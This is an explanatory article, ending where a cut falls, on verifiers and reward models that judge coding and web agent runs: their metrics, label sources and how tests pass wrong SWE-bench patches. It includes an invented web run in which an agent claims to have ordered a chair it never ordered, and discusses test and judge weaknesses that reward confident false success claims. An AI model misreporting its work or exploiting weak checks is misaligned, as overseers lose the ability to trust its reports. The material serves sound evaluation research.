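# Trained verifiers and reward models for coding and web agent runs

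## What is a trajectory verifier, and how is its quality measured?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by acting on a computer, reading the result, and acting again. A trajectory verifier is another model that reads the record of such an attempt and judges whether the agent completed the task. Researchers build a trained verifier by fine-tuning a model on attempts whose outcomes they already know. The alternative is a prompted judge, a general model that gets written instructions but no extra training. In work on agents that operate websites, a trained verifier is usually called a "reward model" because its score often serves as the reward for training an agent.

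A trajectory, or run, is the record of what an agent receives and does. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) represents it as an alternating list of observations and actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ. Each observation o is something the agent receives, such as the task description, the output of a command or an error message. Each action a is something the agent does, such as running a command or editing a file.

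The actions come from a policy model, the language model that decides what to do next. It runs inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, its prompts and the format for its actions. OpenHands, a widely used open-source scaffold, gives the model a command line and a file editor and leaves the planning to it, while Moatless Tools restricts the model to a predefined workflow. Pan and colleagues ran the same 32-billion-parameter model, without further training, in both scaffolds on 300 relatively easy coding tasks. It solved 3% of them in OpenHands and 19% in Moatless Tools.

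### A coding run and a web run

A coding task of the kind that verifiers judge starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed against a code repository. It ends with a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) discusses an issue from Sphinx, which generates documentation for Python code. Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a certain setting was on. An agent given this issue would typically read the report, search the repository for the function that handles the heading, open the file, change some lines, run a few tests and submit.

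The patch that Jimenez and colleagues show came from a simpler set-up, in which a model wrote the whole change in one go, but an agent could easily submit the same patch. The model found the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. Someone who tried only the case in the bug report might well be satisfied, but a test that builds the documentation with the setting off fails.

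In a web example, a user asks an agent to order the best-rated ergonomic chair from an online shop. At each step the agent receives the page's address and its content, perhaps as a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's elements with their roles and text. If the tree lists the "Add to Cart" button as element 1582, the agent's action is to click 1582. The agent searches for chairs, sorts them by rating, opens the top product, adds it to the cart and goes to the checkout, which requires a phone number. It stops there and reports that it has ordered the chair. The run ends with a page state (a chair in the cart, no order) and a closing claim that does not match it.

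Real runs are much longer than these sketches. The successful runs that Pan and colleagues collected for training averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, cite LoLBench, a benchmark of large software changes on which runs take from 53 to 532 turns and use millions of tokens on average.

### Why tests are not enough

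Benchmarks come with their own way of telling success from failure. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python repositories. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after applying the human fix, and kept only those candidates with at least one test that went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The agent does not see these fail-to-pass tests. A patch succeeds if it makes them pass without breaking the older tests, a median of 51 per task.

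Most studies of coding verifiers report on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks released in 2024. According to the SWE-bench website, human annotators checked that each task had a clear description and correct tests and could be solved. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the subset, stopped reporting scores on it because, according to its article *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. This is a problem for verifiers too, since a verifier built on such a model may recognise the right patch from memory.

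The web counterpart is *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which provides 812 tasks on self-hosted working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system. If a task asks for information, a script checks whether the agent's answer is identical to a reference, contains certain words, or means the same thing. Comparing meaning requires a language model, so the rule-based check already includes a small prompted judge. If the task is to change something, a program checks the resulting state. For a request to post a question about needing a car in New York, it finds the latest post and checks that it is in the forum's "nyc" section and contains the phrase "a car in NYC". In the chair example, a check of this kind would look for an order and find none. The route the agent took does not affect the result. Some tasks are deliberately impossible,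 such as finding a phone number that the shop does not publish, and the agent succeeds by answering that the task cannot be done. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of longer and more tedious chores, uses the same kinds of check.

These checks work because somebody prepared them in advance. The fail-to-pass tests come from the fix that the agent is supposed to write, and a fresh issue has no fix yet. The agent can write its own tests, but if it misreads the issue, its tests are likely to contain the same mistake as its patch. On the web, the difficulty is access. Zhou and colleagues could query their shop's database because they ran the shop, and three of them wrote the checking programs by hand. Nobody outside an airline can query its booking database. Hu and Chong give this lack of ready-made checks as the main reason for building verifiers.

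A verifier can also be useful where tests exist. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM* that a model's graded score can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which a pass-or-fail result cannot. Tests also sometimes pass incorrect solutions or fail correct ones.

People use verifiers in three ways. In best-of-k selection, they run an agent several times on a task and submit the attempt with the highest score. They also filter data, keeping only the runs that look successful and fine-tuning a policy model on them. Pan and colleagues did this with 491 runs, though they chose the runs with tests instead of a verifier. Finally, people use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the policy model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

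### What a verifier reads and what it returns

Hu and Chong classify verifiers for coding agents by what they judge and how they are trained, if at all. An outcome verifier judges the end product, usually the patch, while a process verifier also looks for problems in the steps that led to it. Some verifiers involve no training. These are either prompted judges or mechanical procedures, such as the one in Agentless, which generates tests to reproduce the issue and ranks patches by how many they pass. Other verifiers are fine-tuned to return a score. A third group, which Hu and Chong call generalist, is fine-tuned to write an analysis along with its verdict.

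The line between outcome and process verifiers is blurry. The verifier that Pan and colleagues trained reads the entire run and returns one number, the estimated probability that the agent solved the problem, and Hu and Chong list it under outcome. Hu and Chong's own model, SWE-Critix, reads the same sort of record and also ends in a single verdict, yes or no, yet they list it under process, presumably because it goes through the agent's steps and mistakes before it answers. It is clearer to ask whether a verifier reads only the result or the whole run, and whether it judges the run as a whole or scores each step. A model that scores individual steps is a process reward model. The same distinctions apply to web agents, where a verifier may see only the last screenshot and the closing claim, or every page the agent visited.

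A numerical score takes little computation to produce and makes runs easy to rank. A written analysis takes more computation, but a person can check it, and it may show where a failed run went wrong.

### Ten scored runs

The table shows ten invented runs, two attempts at each of five tasks (A to E). The verifier gives each run a score between 0 and 1 and accepts those that score 0.5 or above.

| Run | True outcome | Score | Verdict |
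|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | success | 0.96 | accept |
| A2 | success | 0.78 | accept |
| B1 | success | 0.98 | accept |
| B2 | failure | 0.44 | reject |
| C1 | failure | 0.22 | reject |
| C2 | success | 0.28 | reject |
| D1 | success | 0.72 | accept |
| D2 | failure | 0.94 | accept |
| E1 | success | 0.92 | accept |
| E2 | success | 0.46 | reject |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the true outcome. The verifier is wrong about C2, D2 and E2, so its accuracy is 7 out of 10, or 70%. A verifier that accepted every run without reading it would also be 70% accurate, because seven of the ten runs succeeded.

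Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, which here is 5 of 6, or 83%. Recall on successes is the share of successful runs that the verifier accepts, 5 of 7, or 71%. Recall on failures is the share of failed runs that it rejects, 2 of 3, or 67%. The remaining 33% is over-acceptance, which here comes from one run, D2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, 69%. The accept-everything rule has 100% recall on successes and 0% on failures, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

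Accuracy can even rise when a verifier becomes more lenient. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the verifier also accept C2 and E2, correctly, and B2, wrongly. Accuracy rises to 80%, but recall on failures drops from two thirds to one third.

How misleading accuracy is depends on the share of runs that succeed. In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench issues, so a judge that rejected every patch unread would have been right 98% of the time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At the higher rate, a judge that accepted every patch would be right about 80% of the time.

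Accuracy can be misleading when most runs succeed. In Hu and Chong's test set, 28,741 of 43,445 runs succeeded, so a verifier that accepted every run would be 66% accurate. Before fine-tuning, their general model came close to accepting every run and caught only 51 of the 14,704 failures. After a first round of fine-tuning, it caught 62% of the failures, but its accuracy was 66%, no better than accepting every run.

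These measures all depend on a cut-off, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. All seven successes score above C1, six score above B2, and only A1 and B1 score above D2. The verifier therefore orders 15 of the 21 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only three of the pairs compare two attempts at the same task. A verifier could reach a respectable AUC largely by identifying which tasks are easy, which would not help it choose between two attempts at a hard one.

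Calibration is about whether the scores mean what they seem to mean. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the runs to which it gives 0.7 are successes. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the runs into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the runs:

ECE = Σ (runs in bin ÷ all runs) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|

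With bins 0.1 wide, the example's runs fall into four bins. Four runs score above 0.9, averaging 0.95, and three of them succeeded, so the gap is 0.20. The gaps in the other bins are 0.25 (A2 and D1), 0.05 (B2 and E2) and 0.25 (C1 and C2). Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the runs gives 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.19. With only ten runs, this figure is mostly noise. Shum and colleagues also use ten bins but compute theirs from 16,000 runs.

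A low calibration error doesn't prove that a verifier is good either. A verifier that scores all ten runs 0.7 has zero calibration error, because 70% of them succeeded, but its AUC is 0.5 and its scores can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Conversely, halving all the scores in the table leaves their order and the AUC unchanged, but the verifier then rejects all ten runs.

For best-of-k selection the question is how many tasks end up solved. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a single attempt solves, here 70% when averaged over the two attempts. Oracle pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Every task in the table has a success, so oracle pass@2 is 100%. The verifier picks A1, B1, C2, D2 and E1, of which all but D2 succeeded, and solves 80% of the tasks. It gets task C right even though it rejected both attempts, since only the order counts.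 The gap closed puts the three figures together:

gap closed = (selected success rate − pass@1) ÷ (oracle pass@k − pass@1)

That gives (80 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70), or one third. Picking at random closes none of the gap on average, and a verifier that chose wrongly on B, C and D would solve 40% of the tasks and score −100%. On real benchmarks, fewer tasks have a successful attempt to select. One agent that Pan and colleagues trained solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 42.8% in at least one of sixteen, so more than half of the tasks had no successful attempt. The papers use different names for these measures. "Pass@k" usually means the oracle figure, while the selected success rate is called "Best@k" in Pan and colleagues and "RM@k" in Shum and colleagues.

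The most important measure depends on how the verifier is used. For filtering training data, it is precision at the chosen cut-off, because every false acceptance goes into the data. For selecting among attempts, calibration does not matter. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because every run's score affects training, not just the top one. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at selection. When they used them as rewards, training improved smoothly with one and collapsed with the other, which had a lower AUC and worse calibration.

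## Where do the labels that train a verifier come from?

Training a verifier takes many runs with known outcomes. When Shum and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their coding verifier, versions trained on fewer than about 5,000 labelled runs sometimes chose worse when they had more attempts to choose from. Selection kept improving up to about 25,000 runs and then levelled off. Few research groups can read that many runs by hand, so most verifiers learn from labels that a program or another model produced, and they learn the mistakes in those labels too.

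### Test results

For coding agents, the usual label is the result of the fail-to-pass tests. Once the tests can run, each further label takes only computing time, but getting them to run is harder. According to *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), each repository needs a Docker image, which packages the software that the project depends on, plus the relevant tests, a script to run them and a parser to read the output. Automated pipelines manage this for only a limited share of the repositories they try, and many private or older codebases have no usable tests.

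Agents can work surprisingly well without this set-up. When Zeng and colleagues ran four frontier models in a bare Linux image without the project's dependencies, success rates fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Runs are therefore easy to collect on almost any repository, but without tests nobody knows which of them succeeded.

Four collections of tasks supply most of the test-labelled runs. SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench use real issues together with the tests from the human fix, and SWE-rebench collects them automatically. SWE-smith plants bugs in working code. R2E-Gym derives tasks from past changes to a repository, with model-written tests where needed. Shum and colleagues trained a separate verifier on runs from each of SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the SWE-rebench verifier reached an AUC of 0.814, against 0.781 for SWE-smith and 0.776 for SWE-Gym,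 while the SWE-smith verifier was the best calibrated. Their final recipe mixes runs from all three, mostly from SWE-rebench. The mix was only slightly better than SWE-rebench alone. The success rate of the selected attempts was the same, 61.2%, and the calibration error fell from 0.076 to 0.067.

The largest set of finished runs is CoderForge-Preview, which Hu and Chong used for SWE-Critix. It holds 258,000 OpenHands runs on 51,000 issues in 1,655 repositories, of which 155,000 passed the tests and 103,000 failed. The issues come from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith. Of the runs that Hu and Chong set aside for testing, 59% are on SWE-smith tasks, which have planted bugs. Qwen3-Coder-480B produced every run, so a verifier trained on this set learns the habits of a single agent.

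Hu and Chong cleaned the dataset by discarding the 16% of runs that exceeded 64,000 tokens or ended without a patch. About 60% of the original runs passed, but 66% of those in the test set did, so the filter apparently removed far more failures than successes. The runs left for training a verifier therefore include few examples of agents that wander for a long time or give up.

Shum and colleagues note that tests from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue, so a correct patch can fail them. A wrong patch can pass tests that cover too little. Nobody has checked the tests one by one in the automatically built collections.

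### State checks

For web and computer-use agents, a state check like those in WebArena can label any number of runs on its task with almost no extra effort. But each task needs its own check, which limits the number of tasks. The check also needs a live environment, so it cannot label runs that other people recorded earlier, as Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward*.

Sun and colleagues tried to produce checks in bulk for desktop tasks on Ubuntu. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a screenshot of an open application and a short tutorial, and the model wrote three to five tasks at a time, each with its starting files and its own check. Some checks are Python functions that read a file or the output of a command and return a score between 0 and 1. When no file records the result, the check is a hint for a prompted judge about what to look for. A second model then reviewed the tasks.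 Scripts dropped near-duplicates and confirmed that each function compiled and ran, but not that it checked the right thing. Sun and colleagues took their training labels from a panel of prompted judges.

A state check covers only what its writer thought of. It can pass an agent that did the task but also deleted an unrelated file, and it can fail an agent that met the request in a way the writer didn't foresee.

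### Human annotation

OSReward, a benchmark Sun and colleagues built to test prompted judges, shows how much work careful human labelling takes. Annotators wrote about 1,500 task instructions, and others who had not written them removed the ambiguous or impossible ones, leaving about 800. Agents driven by Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. An automatic filter removed runs spoiled by network failures, frozen machines or anti-bot pages, leaving 1,128.

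Three annotators, from a group of six computer science graduate students, judged each run independently. A purpose-built website replayed the run step by step. The annotators reviewed every screenshot, thought and action, chose a verdict and wrote down their reasons. If the run failed, they also marked what had gone wrong. If it succeeded, they rated how efficiently the agent had worked and judged whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for.

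All three agreed on 75% of the runs. The other 282 went to two senior reviewers, who examined each run together and decided by discussion instead of counting votes. The reviewers threw out 109 runs with remaining quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures, or 1,019 runs in total.

The work took about 800 hours, or roughly 47 minutes per finished label. At that rate, the 70,000 runs that Sun and colleagues later labelled for training would have taken one person about 55,000 hours, or roughly 27 years of full-time work.

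Human labels also contain errors. If three annotators split two to one on a quarter of the runs, a single annotator would disagree with the majority on about one run in twelve. When the senior reviewers went through 373 candidates for a harder subset, they found 18 runs with wrong labels that earlier review had missed.

Some apparent errors come from different definitions of success. The annotators had to fail any run in which the agent answered correctly from memory or by guessing, without confirming the answer in the environment. A WebArena check that compares the answer with a reference would pass the same run. A verifier trained on one kind of label will therefore look inaccurate when tested on the other.

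### Verdicts of prompted judges

A strong general model can label a run for a few cents. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, used a single judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, to filter practice data for desktop agents. They started with human-checked demonstrations, picked points where a different task could branch off, and had an agent attempt the new task. The judge then decided whether the final screen satisfied the task description. This produced 1,777 successful runs at $0.47 each, which covers more than the labels.

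Wei and colleagues sampled 100 runs after this filtering and asked people to judge them without knowing the judge's verdict. The people agreed with the judge on 87 (95% confidence interval 79% to 92%). By Wei and colleagues' description, all 100 runs had passed the filter, so the 13 disagreements are failed runs that the judge let in. The audit does not measure how many good runs the judge rejected.

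Judging was also easier than usual. If the agent drifted from its task, for example by choosing font size 19 instead of 20, a model could revise the task to match. Another step then summarised the whole run in a new description, and the judge compared the run with that description. The result is a set of successful runs for training an agent, but training a verifier would also need failed ones.

Prompted judges tend to be lenient. Sun and colleagues tested 27 of them on OSReward and found that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. To reduce the effect of this leniency on their training labels, they replaced the single judge with a panel.

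Sun and colleagues' corpus, OS-Shepherd-100K, combines new runs by agents from five model families with runs that other projects had published. They could include the published runs because judges, unlike state checks, can label a recording. The largest outside source, OpenCUA, accounts for 38% of all the verdicts. They had several strong judges label each run, varying both the model and the number of screenshots it received, and collected 321,631 verdicts in all. They kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed.

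About 85% of the runs, roughly 70,000, passed this filter, which suggests about four verdicts per run. They became 96,600 training samples, because a run can appear both with a plain verdict and with added quality ratings. Just under 59% of the samples are successes. Each sample includes the written reasoning of a judge that agreed with the label, by default Gemini 3.1 Pro. If every verdict had cost as much as GPT-5.5 did on OSReward, about 4.5 cents, the labels would have cost about $14,000. Two earlier open corpora for reward models are smaller. Web-Shepherd, for websites, has 40,000 samples, and GUI-Shepherd, for phones, has 52,000.

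The filter removes runs on which the judges disagree, including many ambiguous ones, but it keeps runs on which they all make the same mistake. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10% of runs. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1% of runs, and a majority vote is right on about 97%. If they are wrong on the same 10%, they always agree, so the filter keeps every run and 10% of the labels are wrong.

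Judges tested on OSReward tend to make the same mistakes. A vote among the three best judges beat the best single judge by about one percentage point, whereas independent errors would have given a gain of about seven. At least one judge in the pool had the right verdict on 99% of the runs, but a vote cannot identify which judge is right when they disagree.

### The circularity of judge labels

A verifier trained on judges' verdicts learns to predict those verdicts, including the errors that the judges share. For example, if every judge on the panel accepts a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success, the run enters the corpus labelled as a success. During the reinforcement learning stage, Sun and colleagues gave their model a reward of 1.0 for a verdict that matched the label and 0.1 for a properly formatted verdict that did not. The model would therefore get 0.1 for correctly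 rejecting this run and 1.0 for accepting it, so training pushes it towards accepting such runs.

Testing on held-out runs from the same corpus would not expose the problem, because the same panel labeled them. A model that always agreed with the judges would get a perfect score, and a model that was better than the judges would score lower. Only labels made without the judges, by people or by execution, can show that the trained model has surpassed them.

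A trained verifier may still be better than its teacher, because some of a judge's errors are random. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge on the same run again, with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. Agreement between several judges filters out much of this noise, so a model trained on the agreed labels could be more accurate than any single judge. However, training on these labels cannot correct the errors that the judges share.

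Sun and colleagues did test their models on outside labels. They used the human verdicts in OSReward, after screening the training instructions for overlap, and the hand-written checks of three other benchmarks, WebArena, OSWorld (for desktops) and AndroidWorld (for phones). On the human labels, their 9-billion-parameter model, OS-Shepherd-9B, caught 86% of the failed runs, up from 60% before training. So training on judge labels can make a verifier much better. But OS-Shepherd-9B's overall accuracy was 86.1%, slightly below the 87.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model whose reasoning it was mainly trained to imitate.

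The outside checks also showed that the judges shared a tendency to be lenient. On OSWorld, in 88% of the disagreements between eight judges and the benchmark's own checks, the judge accepted a run that the check failed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the check may be wrong in some of these cases, and a person would have to read the disputed runs to tell.

### Labels for single steps

The sources so far mostly give one label per run, but a process reward model needs one per step. People rarely have time to write step labels, so researchers usually infer them from the run's final result.

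In the simplest case, the label for a step answers the question: given the run up to here, how likely is the agent to succeed? There are two standard ways of estimating this. A Monte Carlo estimate uses what actually happened in the end. A temporal-difference estimate uses the model's own current score for the next step, and only the last step uses the real result. Both usually include a discount γ, slightly below 1, which lowers the value of a success that is still many steps away. For a run of T steps with final result R (1 for success, 0 for failure), the training targets are:

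Monte Carlo: target for step t = γ^(T−t) × R

Temporal difference: target for step t = γ × (current score for step t+1), with R as the target for step T

The table shows both for an invented coding run with γ = 0.99. The agent fixes the bug and then undoes the fix while tidying up, so the tests fail and R = 0.

| Step | What the agent does | Model's current score | Monte Carlo target | Temporal-difference target |
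|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reproduces the bug | 0.50 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 2 | finds the faulty function | 0.60 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | fixes it | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 4 | runs its own test, which passes | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | reverts the fix and submits | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The Monte Carlo targets are the same for the good steps as for the fatal one. The model's score for a state like step 3 will settle near the true success rate only after it has trained on many runs, some of which reached such a state and went on to succeed. The temporal-difference targets raise the scores of the first three steps and lower those of the last two, which is closer to how a person would judge this run. But these targets are only as accurate as the model's current scores, which are nearly meaningless early in training.

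If the run had succeeded, the Monte Carlo targets would have been 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. Another version restarts the agent several times from each step and uses the share of continuations that succeed as the target. This separates good steps from bad ones much better, but it takes more compute. Running eight continuations from each of the first four steps would add 32 partial runs to label a single five-step run, and the environment has to be restored to the same state each time.

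An early example in coding is the critic in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025), a post from the team behind OpenHands. This 32-billion-parameter model predicts a reward for every action. Its training labels start from the test result and are computed backward through the run with the rule r_t = 0.99 × r_(t+1). Wang calls this temporal-difference learning, but the rule as written doesn't use the model's predictions, so it amounts to the Monte Carlo target.

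Wang argues that these labels help the model learn which actions contributed to the outcome. They can do so only indirectly, because two successful runs of the same length get identical labels whatever the agent did. The discount also makes a step's label depend on the length of the run. In a successful run of 100 steps, the first step gets 0.37 and the last gets 1. If the tests pass an incorrect patch, every step in the run gets a wrong label.

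### Signals from deployed use

The reactions of people who use an agent for real work are another source of labels. For example, a developer may merge or close the agent's pull request, and may keep the code or rewrite it the next day. These signals take little effort to collect and exist even for repositories without tests, but they are hard to interpret. A developer may merge a faulty patch without noticing the fault or close a correct one because plans have changed, and a lack of reaction doesn't show whether the patch was good.

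Labels from real-world outcomes are also scarce, as the title of *A rubric-supervised critic from sparse real-world outcomes* (Xingyao Wang, Valerie Chen and colleagues, 2026) indicates. The paper presents a newer OpenHands critic trained with the help of a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for describing a run. Hu and Chong list what appears to be the same work as "Critic Rubrics" and describe its method as multi-label classification, in which a model learns to predict several labels for each run at once. A run can then contribute to training even if no user indicated whether it succeeded.

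It is unclear how well this carries over to other uses. When Zeng and colleagues tested the critic on runs from SWE-bench Verified, its AUC was 0.486, no better than chance. They were comparing it with their own verifier, and there is no particular reason to expect a critic trained on real sessions to predict the results of hidden tests. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using labels from one setting in place of labels from another.

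### Reasoning from a teacher model

A verifier that writes an analysis before its verdict needs examples of good analyses. Tests cannot supply these, so a stronger model, the teacher, writes them, and test results serve as a check.

Zeng and colleagues gave the teacher model, GLM-5, an issue, the human fix and an agent's patch. GLM-5 generated questions about the repository, explored the code to answer them and reached a verdict. The researchers kept the record only if the verdict matched the test result, and also dropped answers that took fewer than 4 or more than 30 turns. The remaining examples cover 3,700 issues.

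Keeping only the teacher judgments that match the test results avoids the circularity of pure judge labels, because the tests decide which verdicts are right. But the tests do not check the reasoning, and with only two possible verdicts, a teacher can easily be right for a bad reason. The filter also removes the examples the teacher got wrong, which are likely to be the hardest. If the teacher is lenient, the remaining failures are mainly those that were easy to spot. When a test result is wrong, the filter discards the sound analysis and keeps the mistaken one.

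Hu and Chong used test results to pair a successful and a failed run on the same issue, then had a teacher model, GPT-5.5, explain what made the difference. They then rewrote the explanations so that each dealt with one run. This produced 10,390 annotated runs, 8.7% of their training data; the rest had only test results as labels. Because the teacher compares two runs with different outcomes, it does not have to find the failure unaided, so hard examples can stay in the training data. However, its explanation may depend on a contrast with the other run, which the trained verifier will not be given.

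The table sets the sources side by side.

| Source | Main cost | Scale | How the labels go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | a working environment for each repository | 258,000 runs in CoderForge-Preview | narrow tests fail correct patches; weak tests pass wrong ones |
| State checks | a check for each task and a live environment | 812 tasks in WebArena | they miss whatever the writer did not foresee |
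| Human annotation | about 47 minutes per run | 1,019 runs in OSReward | a few mistakes survive review; the standard may be stricter than a state check |
| Single prompted judge | cents per run | 1,777 accepted runs, Wei and colleagues | the judge accepts too many failed runs |
| Panel of prompted judges | several verdicts per run | about 70,000 runs in OS-Shepherd-100K | shared leniency remains; ambiguous runs are missing |
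| Step labels from the final result | little beyond the final result, unless the agent restarts from each step | one label per step | an error in the final result spreads to every step |
| Deployed use | little, but outcomes are scarce | depends on the number of users | reactions reflect more than correctness |
| Teacher reasoning with test results | a strong model's time, plus the tests | 3,700 issues, Zeng and colleagues; 10,390 runs, Hu and Chong | the verdict may be right for the wrong reason |

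## How often do tests and rule-based checks pass a failed run?

Test suites and state checks supply many of these labels, and both sometimes mark a failed run as a success. The best measurements of these false passes come from SWE-bench Verified. Among patches by 2024 agents that passed the benchmark's tests, about 8% failed the project's full test suite, and an estimate that includes subtler faults puts the false passes at about 11%. There is less evidence for web and desktop agents, partly because some web benchmarks use a prompted judge instead of a rule-based check.

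### How a wrong patch passes

A test tries particular inputs, so a wrong patch passes if it handles those inputs. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library. One of its functions fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and an issue asked for it to handle missing data. The benchmark's test deletes x and y from the same rows. An agent from IBM submitted a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passes because the lengths match in the test, but the function fails if a user's data lacks a single x value.

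A patch can also remove the symptom in a bug report without fixing the cause. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, refuses to create points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that, with automatic evaluation switched off, it also refused ordinary points such as (1, 2). An agent called CodeStory skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The reported example then worked and the benchmark's tests passed, but with evaluation off SymPy now accepted imaginary coordinates too. The human fix kept the check and corrected how it detects imaginary numbers. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, count CodeStory's patch as a regression because it does what the issue asks but breaks something that used to work.

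SWE-bench misses some regressions because it runs only the test files that the human fix changed. One CodeStory patch altered how Django, a web framework, encodes session data under an older setting. The patch passed the benchmark but failed a test of the matching decoder in a file that the benchmark did not run. The test apparently failed because the encoder and decoder were no longer compatible.

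The scoring software also makes mistakes. SWE-bench identifies which tests passed by matching text patterns in the log. When the entry for a Django test ran over two lines, the software recorded the second line, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Yu and colleagues found errors of this sort in the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Correcting them changed the verdict on only 79 patches.

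### How many passing patches are wrong

To find more false passes, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests for each task. The model read the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the repository, then chose the files most likely to need new tests, then the functions, then the lines, and wrote tests to insert there. The researchers repeated the writing step 61 times per task, mostly with a lot of randomness, to get varied tests. They then ran the new tests on the human fix and on every agent patch that had passed the original ones. When a patch's results differed from the human fix's, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. The model calls cost about $1.60 per task.

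They applied this to the December 2024 leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The original tests were too weak on 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. Of the 599 passing patches that agents had submitted for those Lite tasks, 170 were wrong, as were 92 of the 584 for those Verified tasks. With the repaired log reader, the totals rose to 176 wrong patches on Lite and 169 on Verified. Ranks changed for 18 of the 44 Lite entries (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 Verified entries (24.4%).

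These changes in rank came from small changes in score. The corrections removed about four patches per entry, or 1.3 percentage points on Lite and 0.8 on Verified. Scores on the Verified leaderboard were so close that a few false passes could change the order. Amazon's agent had led with 55%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. After Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, both had 53.6%.

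Yu and colleagues probably missed many wrong patches, because they wrote their tests without looking at the patches being tested. Wang and colleagues took the 877 patches from three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and ran every test file in the project on each patch. They ignored tests of coding style and tests that gave random results. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the human fix passed. The share ranged from 7.2% to 8.4% across the three agents.

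A patch can pass every existing test and still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues also built a tool called PatchDiff. It gives GPT-4o-mini the agent's patch and the human fix, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. The tests target functions that lead to the changed code and that the project's own tests call directly, since developers usually have firm expectations of how those functions behave. A test counts only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least one of 20 with the other.

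PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because an issue often leaves room for more than one reasonable solution. Wang and colleagues therefore examined a sample of 77 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: breaks something else | 11 |
| Wrong: fixes only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: adds a harmful change unrelated to the fix | 3 |
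| Wrong: plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

The 11% estimate extends the 22 certain errors among 77 patches to all 260, which gives about 74 wrong patches. Another 23 patches failed the full test suites but were not flagged by PatchDiff, bringing the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. This counts every uncertain patch as correct. If they were all wrong, the estimate would be 31%. The true rate is probably closer to 11%, since a reader with the human fix and a failing test would usually recognise a serious error, but we can't confirm that from this study. One researcher did most of the judging alone and consulted a second only on doubtful cases.

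In 21 of the 77 sampled cases, the agent's patch differed from the human's because the agent changed something the human had left alone. The difference came from something the agent left out in only 4 cases. Existing tests are unlikely to cover unexpected changes, so these are worth looking for in a patch.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Another way to check a passing patch is to ask the project's maintainers whether they would accept it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports such a review, run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models, ranging from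 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

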